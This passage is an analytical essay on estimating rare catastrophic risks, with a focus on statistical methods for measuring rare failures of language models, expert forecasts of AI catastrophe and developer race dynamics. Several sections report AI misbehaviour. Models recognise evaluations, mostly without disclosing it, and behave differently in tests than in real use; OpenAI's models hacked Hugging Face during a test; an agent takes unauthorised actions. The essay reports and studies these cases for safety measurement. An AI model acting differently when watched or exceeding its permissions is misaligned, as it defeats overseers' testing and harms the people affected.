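Physicists have had to respond to critics who suggested that particle colliders might destroy the Earth. The legal scholar Richard Posner put the cost of human extinction at $600 trillion or more. At $600 trillion, a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction is an expected loss of $600,000, which is small compared with the cost of a collider. This comparison depends on whether the one-in-a-billion estimate is right.

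Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that an expert's figure is really the probability of disaster *if the expert's argument is sound*. The theory may be wrong, the model may leave something out, or someone may have made an arithmetical mistake. If A means that the argument is sound and X is the disaster, then

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A).

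Suppose the argument gives a risk of one in a billion, has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and leaves a one-in-a-thousand risk if it is. Then

P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁶.

The overall risk is about one in a million, a thousand times the claimed figure, so the expected loss in Posner's terms rises from $600,000 to about $600 million. Refining the calculation until it gives one in a trillion would make almost no difference, because nearly all the risk comes from the possibility of a flaw. A second, independent argument for safety would help much more. If it were equally reliable, the chance that both were flawed would be one in a million, and the overall risk would fall to about two in a billion. But the two arguments would have to fail independently, as an aircraft's two computers must.

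Ord and colleagues use the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, as their test case. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that one physicist spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that the machine would cause a black-hole disaster, although physicists had published no such figure. No human argument is reliable enough to support such a small probability by itself. The correction matters when the claimed risk is far smaller than the chance of a mistake. For the household's 1% flood, the same two one-in-a-thousand figures change almost nothing.

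One objection is that the last two numbers are guesses. If the risk under a flawed argument were one in a million, the total would be two in a billion, and if it were one in ten, the total would be one in 10,000. Records of past errors provide some evidence of how often scientific arguments fail. They provide much less evidence of how dangerous a collider would be if the argument for its safety failed, because a flaw in that argument is not evidence of danger.

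*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies to a similar complaint about estimates of AI risk by pointing out that risk managers often have to rely on imprecise and contested expert judgments. They have no alternative when they have to decide. That justifies using guesses but does not make them accurate. The formula is better for showing that a claimed risk of one in a billion lacks support than for showing that the true risk is one in a million.

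### Choosing without one agreed model

Robert Lempert and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed robust decision making for long-term policy. Analysts test each option in many models, often thousands, with different assumptions, instead of relying on a single model. They look for the conditions in which an option performs unacceptably badly, revise the option to deal with them, and test it again.

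Suppose a town has three models of its river and cannot agree which is right. The table gives the total cost of each plan, including average flood damage, in millions of dollars.

| Plan | Mild model | Middle model | Severe model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No levee | 5 | 40 | 200 |
| Low levee | 12 | 20 | 90 |
| High levee | 30 | 31 | 40 |
| Low levee built so that it can be raised | 15 | 22 | 45 |

If the town cannot afford more than $50 million, the first two plans fail in the severe model. The adjustable levee is not the cheapest in any model, but it is always within $10 million of the cheapest, while the high levee can be $25 million worse. Minimax regret would also select the adjustable levee. The method often works like that rule, except that analysts can revise the options and need not reduce the answer to one score.

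The method still requires probabilities. If the mild model had a 95% chance of being right, the middle one 4% and the severe one 1%, building nothing would cost $8.4 million on average and the adjustable levee $15.6 million. A town that could survive the worst case might then reasonably build nothing. But the analysis can make the question easier. If only the mild and severe models are possible, the adjustable levee is cheaper on average once the severe model has more than about a 6% chance of being right. People who cannot agree on an exact probability may still agree on whether it is above or below 6%.

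Someone also has to choose the models and decide what counts as acceptable. If analysts include a model in which the river rises ten metres, every plan might fail, but if they leave it out, they treat that flood as impossible. Counting the models in which a plan succeeds doesn't solve this, because analysts can produce any number of similar models and have no reason to assume they are all equally likely. A plan that does acceptably in every model may still fail in a disaster that none of them includes.

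## Measuring how often an AI system fails

A limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours is useful only if someone can show that an aircraft meets it. Showing that an AI system meets such a limit is harder, partly because people use AI systems so much. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, cite a figure of 2.5 billion messages a day for ChatGPT. At that rate, ChatGPT receives 90 million messages in under an hour, while a fleet of a thousand aircraft might take 30 years to fly 90 million hours. A failure with a one-in-a-million chance per message would happen about 2,500 times a day, and one with a one-in-a-billion chance would happen about 900 times a year.

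A failure can be very rare per use and still be likely to happen over many uses. If the chance of failure is one in a billion per use, the chance of at least one failure in three billion uses is 95%.

### What a clean record shows

The same arithmetic tells testers what they can conclude from a run of trials without a failure. If n independent trials each have a chance p of failure, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that would still produce a clean record 5% of the time satisfies

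(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. To put a 95% upper bound of one in a million on a failure rate, a tester needs about three million clean trials, and a bound of one in a billion takes three billion. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the tester would then need 4.7 million trials to reach one in a million.

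A test that produces no failures gives only an upper bound on the failure rate. In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026), Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz trained the language model Qwen3-8B to write more secure code. On one small task, 2,000 trials typically produced no failures, which puts the upper bound at 0.15% by the rule of three. The model also typically had no failures before the training, so 2,000 trials could not show whether the training had helped. It took a few hundred thousand trials to show that it had.

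Many safety tests run each prompt only a few times. A model that fails 1% of the time on some prompt will pass all three of three trials 97% of the time. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) found that models with similar scores on such short tests could fail at substantially different rates when the same prompts were repeated many times.

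Estimating a failure rate takes even more trials than bounding it. With n trials and a failure rate of p, the standard error is about 1/√(np) as a fraction of the rate, so an error of 10% requires about 100 observed failures. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) note in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* that this takes about 10¹¹ runs for a one-in-a-billion event. ChatGPT would take 40 days to receive that many messages.

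### Making failures common and correcting for it

Rare-event estimation can reduce the number of trials. One method, importance sampling, tests an altered version of the system that fails often and then corrects for the alteration. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, explain how this works for language models. These write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and compute a probability for every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the chosen tokens gives the exact probability of a whole answer. If answer y has probability p(y) under the original model and q(y) under the altered one, then N answers from the altered model give

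estimated failure rate = (1/N) × the sum of p(y)/q(y) over the answers that fail.

Suppose the original model fails once in a million answers and the altered one fails once in ten, always in the same way. A thousand answers from the altered model will contain about 100 failures, and each counts as 1/100,000 of a failure. The estimated failure rate for the original model is 100 × 1/100,000 ÷ 1,000, or one in a million.

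This can give very inaccurate estimates if the model can fail in more than one way. Suppose 40% of the original failures are of type A and 60% are of type B, and the alteration makes type A happen once in ten answers but type B only once in 100,000. In 99% of batches of 1,000 answers, type B never appears, and the estimate is about 0.4 in a million. In nearly all the others, one type B failure counts so heavily that the estimate is about 60 times too high. Almost every estimate is therefore wrong, even though the method is right on average, and a tester who has seen only type A failures has no warning of this.

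Yang and colleagues credit an earlier paper, *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), with cutting the number of samples needed to estimate the probability of harmful outputs by a factor of 10 to 20, for outputs with a chance of about one in 10,000. They studied much rarer outcomes, with more than 300 events as rare as one in a billion. Their models were GPT-2 Small and a version of Gemma-2 with 2.6 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. They mostly used harmless events, such as a particular token appearing somewhere in a passage, because they could work out the true probabilities separately.

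For these token events with probabilities below one in 10 million, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, counting the work of building the altered model. When each estimate used 128 answers from GPT-2, 95% of the estimates typically fell within a factor of about 16 of the true probability. That is precise enough to distinguish one in a billion from one in a million, but not from one in 100 million.

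Reichherzer and colleagues also start from an altered model, but they estimate how quickly its failure rate falls as they undo the alteration, and extend that trend back to the original model. Using batches of 1,024 labelled trials, plus a larger number of unlabelled ones, they estimated 41 failure rates for versions of Qwen3-8B, and 37 were within a factor of three of the directly counted rates. The table shows five of the 12 estimates for their harder coding tasks, alongside importance sampling estimates from the same trials. A figure of 1 means the estimate exactly matches the direct count.

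| Rate by direct count | Known failures that the altered model also produced | Trend estimate ÷ count | Importance sampling ÷ count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 in 100,000 | 0% | 1.3 | 0.013 |
| 10 in 100,000 | 0% | 0.86 | 11 |
| 8 in 100,000 | 12% | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| 390 in 100,000 | 90% | 5.0 | 1.3 |
| 19 in 100,000 | 97% | 1.9 | 1.1 |

Importance sampling worked well when the altered model failed in the same ways as the original, but its estimates were up to 77 times too low when it did not. The direct counts are rough, since the second row is based on only five failures, but that cannot explain a 77-fold error. A tester would not know which row applied, because filling in the second column requires the large direct count that the method is meant to avoid.

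### Reaching a rare failure in steps

Splitting estimates the probability of a rare event by breaking it into a series of likelier ones. A river has to reach a house's doorstep before it can reach the windows, and the windows before the roof. If there are eight such levels, and a flood has a one-in-ten chance of reaching each level after reaching the one before, the chance of reaching all eight is 10⁻⁸. A tester can simulate 1,000 floods, keep the 100 or so that reach the first level, copy them until there are 1,000 again, and continue the simulation from there. After eight rounds, the tester multiplies the fractions of floods that reached each level to get the estimate.

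In the ideal case, those 8,000 partial runs give a relative standard error of about 27%. Plain sampling would need about 1.4 billion runs to match that. The real error is larger than in the ideal case because copied runs share part of their history.

Splitting also needs a good measure of progress towards failure, which is easy to find for a river and difficult for a half-written answer. Liu and colleagues compared several measures on a model with 33 million parameters, trained on children's stories, to estimate how often it would continue one particular opening with a toxic story. About a million plain samples had given a rate of 1.2 in 100,000. When they judged progress by how toxic the text was so far, splitting needed about 2.6 times as many samples as plain sampling, because early text gives little sign of how the story will end. The best version used the model's internal activity for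 the early part of the story and needed about half as many samples as plain sampling.

The average of 40 estimates from that version differed from the plain-sampling figure by 4%. That agreement was partly luck, because the individual estimates varied so much that an average of 40 has a standard error of about 25%. Liu and colleagues also tested Llama-3.1-8B on harmful requests from a safety benchmark. In the three categories they highlight, their average estimates were off by 14% to 26%, and those of the rival methods by at least 31%. But those failures were common enough, at rates of 0.25% to 3.8%, for plain sampling to measure them.

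Splitting draws every sample from the original model, so testers can reuse the samples if they change their definition of failure. Liu and colleagues widened their definition of a toxic story until the rate rose from about 4 to 29 in 100,000. When they reused their samples, the estimates from splitting were 1% to 14% off, while those from two methods that steer the model towards the original kind of failure were about 60% too low.

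### Extrapolating from the worst queries

The methods described so far mostly estimate how often a system will fail on a fixed query. In use, the queries vary too, and a few of them may account for most of the danger. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the chance of failure for each query in a test set, then use the ten most failure-prone queries to forecast the highest chance of failure for any query in a much larger set.

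They plot −log(−log p) for those ten queries against the logarithm of the share of queries that are at least as bad, and extend a straight line through the points. In effect, this assumes that log p for the worst query moves towards zero by the same proportion each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose the worst of 100 queries fails with probability 10⁻⁶ and the worst of 1,000 with probability 10⁻⁴. The exponent has moved a third of the way to zero, so the forecast is 10^−2.7, or about 1 in 460, for the worst of 10,000 queries and about 1 in 60 for the worst of 100,000. A test with 1,000 queries and one answer to each would probably find no failures.

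Jones and colleagues tested this on Claude models from 2024, using automatically written queries that asked for dangerous information. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure, compared with 72% across all the sizes they tried. Forecasts that are too low give false reassurance. Theirs were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted one curve to all the queries.

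With only ten points, the result depends on which queries happen to be in the test set. The largest sets were also at most 1,000 times the size of the test sets, whereas a day of ChatGPT's messages is 2.5 million times the size of a 1,000-query test set.

### How bad is an underestimate?

To compare estimation methods, researchers have to decide how much each kind of error matters. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, propose a scoring rule that makes this choice explicit. If the true rate is q and the estimate is p, the loss is

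∫ (t − q)(t + ε)^−α dt, from t = q to t = p.

The tiny constant ε keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero, which often happens with rare events. Rescaling the loss then makes an error of a given factor count about equally at any level of rarity. The parameter α sets how much worse it is to guess too low than too high. Without ε, the losses for a tenfold error are as follows.

| α | Estimate ten times too high | Estimate ten times too low |
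|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.7 | 1.4 |
| 1.5 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 6.7 |

Parulekar and Liu used the rule to compare their own splitting method with an older method that tends to overestimate. They tested both on three very small language models, with one, two and four layers, and on events with rates between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. At α = 1.5, splitting did better on two models and tied on the third, but at α = 2 the older method did better. The estimates were the same in both comparisons, so the choice of α determined which method counted as more accurate.

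The choice of α is a judgement about how bad underestimates are relative to overestimates, so no experiment can determine the right value. Setting α to 2 treats a tenfold underestimate as nearly five times as bad as a tenfold overestimate. That may be reasonable if an underestimate would put a dangerous system into use and an overestimate would only delay a useful one by a month, but it would be a poor choice for a spelling checker. Squared error and the other usual measures also have a balance built in, so anyone who uses them makes this judgement, whether or not they state it.

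Parulekar and Liu show that their rule never rewards misreporting a known rate, but when the rate is uncertain, the best number to report can depend on α. Suppose a tester thinks the rate is equally likely to be one in a million or one in 10,000. With their rescaling, the tester minimizes expected loss by reporting one in 100,000 at α = 1.5 and about one in 20,000 at α = 2. A regulator who treated one in 20,000 as a neutral measurement and then doubled the weight of rare disasters, as Buchak's theory allows, would be adding caution twice. It would be clearer to report a range of plausible rates and account for the consequences when making the decision.

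### From trials to real use

All these methods estimate how often a system fails under test conditions. The rate may differ in real use, partly because people ask different things. Suppose a model fails once in 1,000 answers to an unusual kind of request. If that kind makes up one in a million test queries but one in 1,000 real ones, the failure rate is one in a billion in the tests and one in a million in use. Running more tests with the same mix of queries would only give a more precise estimate of the test rate. Jones and colleagues assume that test and real queries come from the same source, but point out that people who want to misuse a model may adapt their queries to it.

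Repeating the same queries also adds less information than running the same number of new ones. Three million trials could consist of 3,000 queries repeated 1,000 times each. If some queries always cause a failure and the rest never do, the repeats add no information, and a test with no failures bounds the share of bad queries at only 3 in 3,000. Broadwater warns that error bars that assume independent trials may be too optimistic if a model's repeated outputs are correlated.

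Failures can also be correlated in use, because millions of people use copies of the same model. If each of 2.5 billion daily messages independently has a one-in-a-million chance of failing, about 2,500 fail each day. A fault that has a one-in-a-million chance each day of affecting every message causes the same average number of failures, but almost every day passes without any, and when the fault occurs, all 2.5 billion messages fail. Three million trials on an ordinary day would not distinguish the second system from a perfect one. Similarly, an insurer whose customers all live along the same river may receive no flood claims for years and then receive claims from all of them at once.

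A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. In the worst case, where a model behaves well whenever it suspects a test and never suspects one in real use, only 4% of the trials would be informative. Three million trials without a failure would then count as 120,000, and the upper bound on the failure rate would rise from one in a million to one in 40,000.

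The 96% figure does not show that this happens, because a model can consider the possibility of a test without being sure of it, and it might be just as suspicious in real use. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that in an earlier test, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, so reading a model's answers would miss most cases.

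There is less evidence about how recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the blogger cheema (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that in 43% of audit transcripts, Mythos 5.2 internally treated the situation as a test and this shaped a choice. But cheema objects that Anthropic says little or nothing about the direction or size of the effect.

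Recognizing that it is being tested need not make a model look safer. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations in real use at OpenAI. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the test's correct purpose or an incorrect one shifted its success rate substantially, in opposite directions. It is difficult to correct a test result for recognition because the error can go in either direction.

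Developers can avoid some of these problems by monitoring real use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes monitoring during training and deployment alongside fixed tests and adversarial audits. Monitoring covers the queries people send, but it detects a failure only after it has begun. That delay is acceptable for an offensive story or a fixable bug, but much less acceptable for irreversible harm.

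### Frequent failures and a single catastrophe

A company can estimate the losses from a frequent minor failure much as an insurer does for house fires, because the failure has happened many times under similar conditions. If it happens 2,500 times a day and costs $20 each time, the loss is $50,000 a day, and the company can tell from a few weeks of records whether a repair has reduced it.

Catastrophes caused by AI systems have no such record. Testers can at best measure a possible first step, such as an agent taking an action that nobody authorised. Suppose they find that this happens once in a billion uses, or about 900 times a year at ChatGPT's volume. If each case had a one-in-a-million chance of leading to catastrophe, the yearly risk would be about 0.09%. If the chance were one in 10,000, it would be about 9%. Even if testers measured the first step to within a few per cent, the overall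 risk would still be uncertain by a factor of 100, because nobody has data on how often such an action leads to catastrophe.

This calculation also does not cover a catastrophe that begins in a way nobody thought to test. A very low figure is only as reliable as the argument behind it, as Ord and colleagues showed for particle colliders. Decision makers have to rely on judgement, including experts' forecasts, to assess the chance that an ordinary failure turns into a catastrophe and the routes to catastrophe that no test covers.

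## Judging and deciding about AI catastrophe

In May and June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of AI experts how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the people alive within five years. The experts answered for a scenario of slow progress, in which AI is only a capable assistant in 2030, and one of rapid progress, in which AI matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical work. The table gives the median answers for these scenarios from the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) and the figures without any assumption about progress from its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

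| AI catastrophe by | Slow progress | No assumption | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 0.3% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 5% | 10% |

A 5% risk of AI catastrophe, spread evenly over the years to 2100, is about 1 in 1,450 a year. That is well below the household's 1% chance of a flood. But British regulators consider it intolerable for an accident that kills 50 people to have a yearly chance above 1 in 5,000, and an AI catastrophe would kill more than 800 million. Even the lowest figure in the table, 0.08%, is eight times Buffon's threshold for ignoring a risk.

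Experts and superforecasters in the same survey generally thought a smaller AI disaster was more likely than not. The institute asked about an event that kills at least 50 people or does at least $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median estimate was 62% among experts and 70% among superforecasters, who have exceptional records on shorter-term questions. Members of the public said 35%. Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, or from cyberattacks.

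### What the forecasts can establish

The survey is useful as a record of what informed people believe, because policy debates often rely on probabilities that nobody states, but it cannot show that those beliefs are right. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, says in Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, that nobody knows how to elicit forecasts of very unlikely events, so the figures could be too high or too low.

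If no AI catastrophe happens by 2030, that will be only weak evidence about which forecasters were right. A forecaster who put the risk at 0.08% gave a 99.92% probability to no catastrophe, and one who put it at 1% gave 99%. The result would favour the first forecaster by a factor of only 1.01, although their estimates of the risk differ by a factor of about 12.

Researchers can check shorter-term forecasts. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers 38 questions from a 2022 tournament that now have answers. Forecasters underestimated AI progress, superforecasters most of all. Since the experts in the 2026 survey expected more danger if progress is rapid, people who underestimate progress may underestimate the danger too. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reports that superforecasters in 2022 put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at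 0.01%. The experts' 0.3% is 30 times higher, but they are a different group, so the gap doesn't measure how far anyone changed their mind.

Discussion does little to bring forecasters' estimates closer together. Karger describes a project with 22 people, some worried about AI and others sceptical of the danger. The worried group put the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at about 25%, and the sceptics put it at 0.1%. After perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject, they understood each other's arguments but had barely changed their estimates. Learning the answer to even the most informative question about events before 2030 would be expected to narrow the gap by only about one percentage point. Much of their disagreement was about timing, since the worried group put the chance of a broader set of AI disasters over the next 1,000 years at 40% and the sceptics put it at 30%.

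A median doesn't show such a split. If these sceptics made up a bare majority of a panel, its median would be 0.1%. But someone who thought the two groups equally likely to be right should put the risk at about 12.6%, because the higher figure dominates the average, as it did with Weitzman's two curves for global warming. A decision maker therefore needs the whole range of answers.

In September 2026, the median forecast of four leading AI models was 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100, all higher than the experts' figures. An AI model had matched superforecasters on the institute's benchmark in July, which is good reason to take these forecasts seriously. But Alexander (2026) points out in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that researchers still need to learn how far this success extends to unusual questions, such as what would happen if some other event occurred. The four models' forecasts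 for 2050 also ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%.

The same caution applies to the experts' table. They put the risk by 2100 five times as high under rapid progress as under slow progress, but a policy of slowing down wouldn't necessarily cut the risk to a fifth. Worlds with slow progress may differ in other ways, such as AI being harder to build.

### Biases in both directions

Some writers think people worry too little about AI. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*, cites research on flood plains in which people seemed to treat the worst recent flood as the worst possible one. Dams and levees reduced the number of floods, but people then took fewer precautions, and average yearly damage rose. Yudkowsky expects people to underestimate the risk of extinction too, because humanity has never experienced it. Years of using AI with only minor failures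 could have the same effect.

*Cognitive Biases Contributing to AI X-risk*, an excerpt from a 2018 draft, applies several well-replicated findings to AI developers. People overestimate their control over events and think that misfortunes are less likely to happen to them than to others. They come to like things through repeated exposure, and they persist with failing projects they have invested in. A team might therefore trust a system because they built it and have worked with it for months. According to the excerpt, overestimating technological risks does not seem to be holding back AI development.

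Fear and vivid stories could have the opposite effect. Davies and Roy-Stang (2025), in *Human biases and remedies in AI safety and alignment contexts*, suggest that films about killer robots or repeated headlines about extinction could make AI seem more dangerous than it is. They add that companies can also use repetition, by constantly advertising that their products are safe.

Detail has a similar double effect. Yudkowsky cites an experiment in which business students would pay $17.19 on average for terrorism insurance on a flight home from Thailand, but only $7.44 for insurance on the whole trip, which included that flight. A detailed story about how an AI escapes might likewise seem more probable than the general claim that AI will cause some disaster. Detailed reassurance can mislead in the same way. If safety depends on seven safeguards *all* working, and each has an independent 90%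 chance, the chance of safety is only 48%. (If any one of the seven is enough, the chance of failure is one in 10 million, so it matters which kind of safeguard a developer has.)

| Claimed error | Likely effect on judgements of AI | Where the evidence comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Treating past losses as the upper limit | Too little concern | Floods |
| Illusion of control and optimism | Too little concern | Accidents, illness and other personal risks |
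| Persisting with a failing project | Keeping an unsafe design | Management and software projects |
| Overrating detailed stories | Too much fear or too much reassurance | Travel insurance and political forecasts |
| Believing repeated claims | Either | Experiments with repeated statements |
| Underestimating AI progress | Too little concern | Forecasts about AI |

Only the last row concerns judgements about AI, and there researchers mainly measured progress on benchmarks, not the chance of disaster. The other claims are plausible extensions of work on other subjects. Davies and Roy-Stang say researchers still need to test whether the biases they discuss apply to AI. They suggest, among other things, asking people how they first and most recently heard about advanced AI and checking whether the answers predict their views. A correlation would not show much, because people who already fear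 AI may seek out frightening material.

A better test would work even if nobody knew the true risk. Researchers could ask one group for the chance that AI causes a disaster by 2050, and another for the chance that it does so through a particular cyberattack described in detail. If the second group gave the higher figure, at least some of the answers would be wrong, because the cyberattack is only one of the ways AI could cause a disaster. Without such a test, each side can attribute the other's estimates to bias, but that doesn't show whether 0.1% or 25% is closer to the truth.

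A recent incident is further evidence that near misses don't always make people complacent. In 2026, during a cybersecurity test, OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The blog post *The Pacing of the Frontier* reports that many people became far more alarmed as they learned the details. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warning that a more capable swarm of equally misaligned models "could have caused catastrophic damage". These reactions are consistent with what Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin found, that near misses can make people more cautious when they show how close a disaster came. But this is a single case, and people who follow AI safety closely may not have reacted like everyone else.

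### Racing without misjudging the risk

Developers may also take large risks knowingly. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, an estimate of a 25% chance of human extinction within a few decades. Anthropic continues to build more powerful models anyway, so the reason can't be that he thinks the risk is negligible.

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, offers an explanation from game theory. A simplified version has two developers. The first to deploy wins a prize worth 100 if all goes well, and the other gets nothing. Either deployment has a 10% chance of a disaster that costs each of them D. A developer that deploys first can expect

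0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × D = 90 − 0.1D,

while one that lets its rival go first can expect −0.1D. Deploying is better by 90 whatever the value of D, because both developers suffer the disaster whoever causes it. If D is 2,000, the developers can expect −110 for going first and −200 for going second. Both therefore rush, although both would be better off, at zero, if neither deployed.

The cancellation holds only if the rival would deploy anyway and be just as dangerous. If waiting reduced the chance of disaster from 10% to 9%, perhaps because the extra time improved safety research, a developer should wait if D was above 9,000. Tan contrasts the model with one by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in which mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of going first. In that model the players choose before the race begins, whereas Tan assumes it is already under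 way.

Beliefs about rivals can make the race worse. Suppose a developer thinks its own system has a 10% chance of causing disaster and its rival's has a 20% chance. Going first is then better by 90 + 0.1D, where D is how bad the developer thinks a disaster would be, so the more it fears a disaster, the more eager it should be to win. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) defends Anthropic's strategy this way, putting the chance of a good outcome at 80% if Anthropic moves quickly and 60% if someone else does. But if every developer believes it is the safest, most of them are wrong. Strategy and optimism can therefore both drive the race, and evidence of one does not rule out the other.

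Ordinary commercial motives are another possibility. Amodei accepts in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom. Karpf replies in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Amodei's moral concerns and self-interest cannot be aligned, and notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's sale of shares to the public.

Better information could help developers who misjudge the risk, but it would do little for those racing against competitors. Tan proposes making developers liable for the harm they cause and requiring the winner to share the prize. In the example, a penalty above 900 on whoever caused a disaster would remove the advantage of going first. But a penalty deters a developer only if it could pay and expects courts to exist afterwards, so liability works better for disasters that society would survive.

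### What one chance in a million is worth

Suppose a precaution would cut the chance of a disaster that kills 10% of humanity by one in a million, from 5% to 4.9999%. About 8.2 billion people are alive, so the disaster would kill 820 million, and the precaution saves

0.000001 × 820,000,000 = 820 lives

in expectation. As with one household's payment towards the levee, the change in the risk is tiny but the risk itself is not.

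If the precaution delays useful AI, the delay would also lead to deaths. The table shows how long a delay the 820 lives would justify, under three assumptions about how many deaths AI would prevent once it was in full use.

| Lives AI would save each year | Lives lost per day of delay | Longest delay worth accepting |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 270 | 3 days |
| 1 million | 2,700 | 7 hours |
| 10 million | 27,000 | 43 minutes |

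Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. For someone who agrees, a row near the bottom applies, and a day of delay is worth accepting only if they expect it to reduce the risk by at least about 33 in a million. The benefits are as uncertain as the danger, so a calculation that includes only one of them will be misleading.

Expected utility theory gives that answer if every death counts equally. Under that theory, the precaution would be worth more if the disaster would also destroy institutions or prevent future generations from existing. Buchak's theory, with r(p) = p², would give about 1,560 instead of 820.

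Small-probability discounting gives different answers depending on what we compare with the threshold. The 5% risk is far too large to ignore, so a rule that applies the threshold to the whole risk still counts the 820 lives. State discounting applies the threshold only to the one-in-a-million chance that this precaution prevents the disaster. That chance is below both Buffon's and Condorcet's thresholds, so the 820 lives count for nothing. A society that treated 10,000 such precautions this way would reject them all, although together they would save 8.2 million lives in expectation.

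Surprisingly, under maximin the precaution is also the worse choice, because the disaster remains possible and the worst case becomes the disaster plus the losses from delay. Only a measure that ruled out the disaster would satisfy the rule. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose a measure that comes closer, an international agreement led by the United States and China to halt dangerous advances until AI development can proceed without catastrophic risks. People could keep using current, safe AI.

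In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei opposes a halt because he considers it infeasible, does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, and thinks that careful choices can make the risks "very small". Maximin can't settle this dispute, because halting and continuing both have terrible worst cases. Under expected utility theory, the answer depends on how much a halt would reduce the risk. If it removed the whole 5% risk, it would save 41 million lives in expectation, enough to justify about four years of delay even if AI would save 10 million lives a year. If it only postponed the risk, or moved development to less careful countries, it might not justify even a month's delay.

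### Risk limits for developers

AI developers usually set thresholds for what a model can do, whereas aviation and nuclear regulators limit the probability of an accident. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 developers signed commitments on frontier AI safety. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), companies have since published frameworks with capability thresholds that would trigger safeguards, such as stronger security or a pause in deployment. A threshold might be the ability to give serious help to someone building a biological weapon.

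*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) points out that capability is a proxy for risk that omits the likelihood and severity of harm. Two equally capable models may pose very different risks if one has strong safeguards and the other is free to download. Many developers also look only at marginal risk, the amount a model adds to a baseline, and they choose different baselines. If the baseline is whatever is already available, small increases can accumulate. If twenty models in succession each added 5% to the existing risk, the total would be 2.7 times as high, though no single model would look dangerous. The proposed US rules for reactors avoid this by capping the total risk as well as each change.

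*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes limits on the expected harm from misuse that would apply to every company. Analysts would divide each danger into scenarios, estimate the harm with and without AI, and use indicators such as benchmark scores to estimate how much harm a given model adds. This is an improvement because regulators could compare companies and weigh the harm against the cost of a precaution. The difficult step is converting a benchmark score into a number of deaths. If an estimate is uncertain by a factor of 100, as it may be for how likely an unauthorised action is to lead to a catastrophe, a model could appear to be ten times below the limit and actually be ten times above it.

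Developers can also exclude a danger before measuring it. One framework quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) covers a catastrophic outcome only if the developer can identify a causal pathway to it and simulate a threat along that pathway. This rule keeps attention on dangers that someone can act on, but it gives no weight to any disaster that nobody has yet imagined in detail.

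### Separating the story from the price

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to reduce that gap. One group would write detailed scenarios of AI catastrophes, and a separate group of insurance underwriters would estimate how likely each scenario is and the losses it would cause. Decision makers would then combine the estimates, and the process would repeat.

The scheme has a precedent in terrorism insurance. In 2024 a US government programme asked insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium across part of Atlanta. The scenario specified the street corner, the amount of explosive and the direction of the wind. The exercise shows that insurers can estimate the cost of damage from an event that has never happened. But the question quoted in the paper covers only losses, and for AI the probability is harder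 to estimate.

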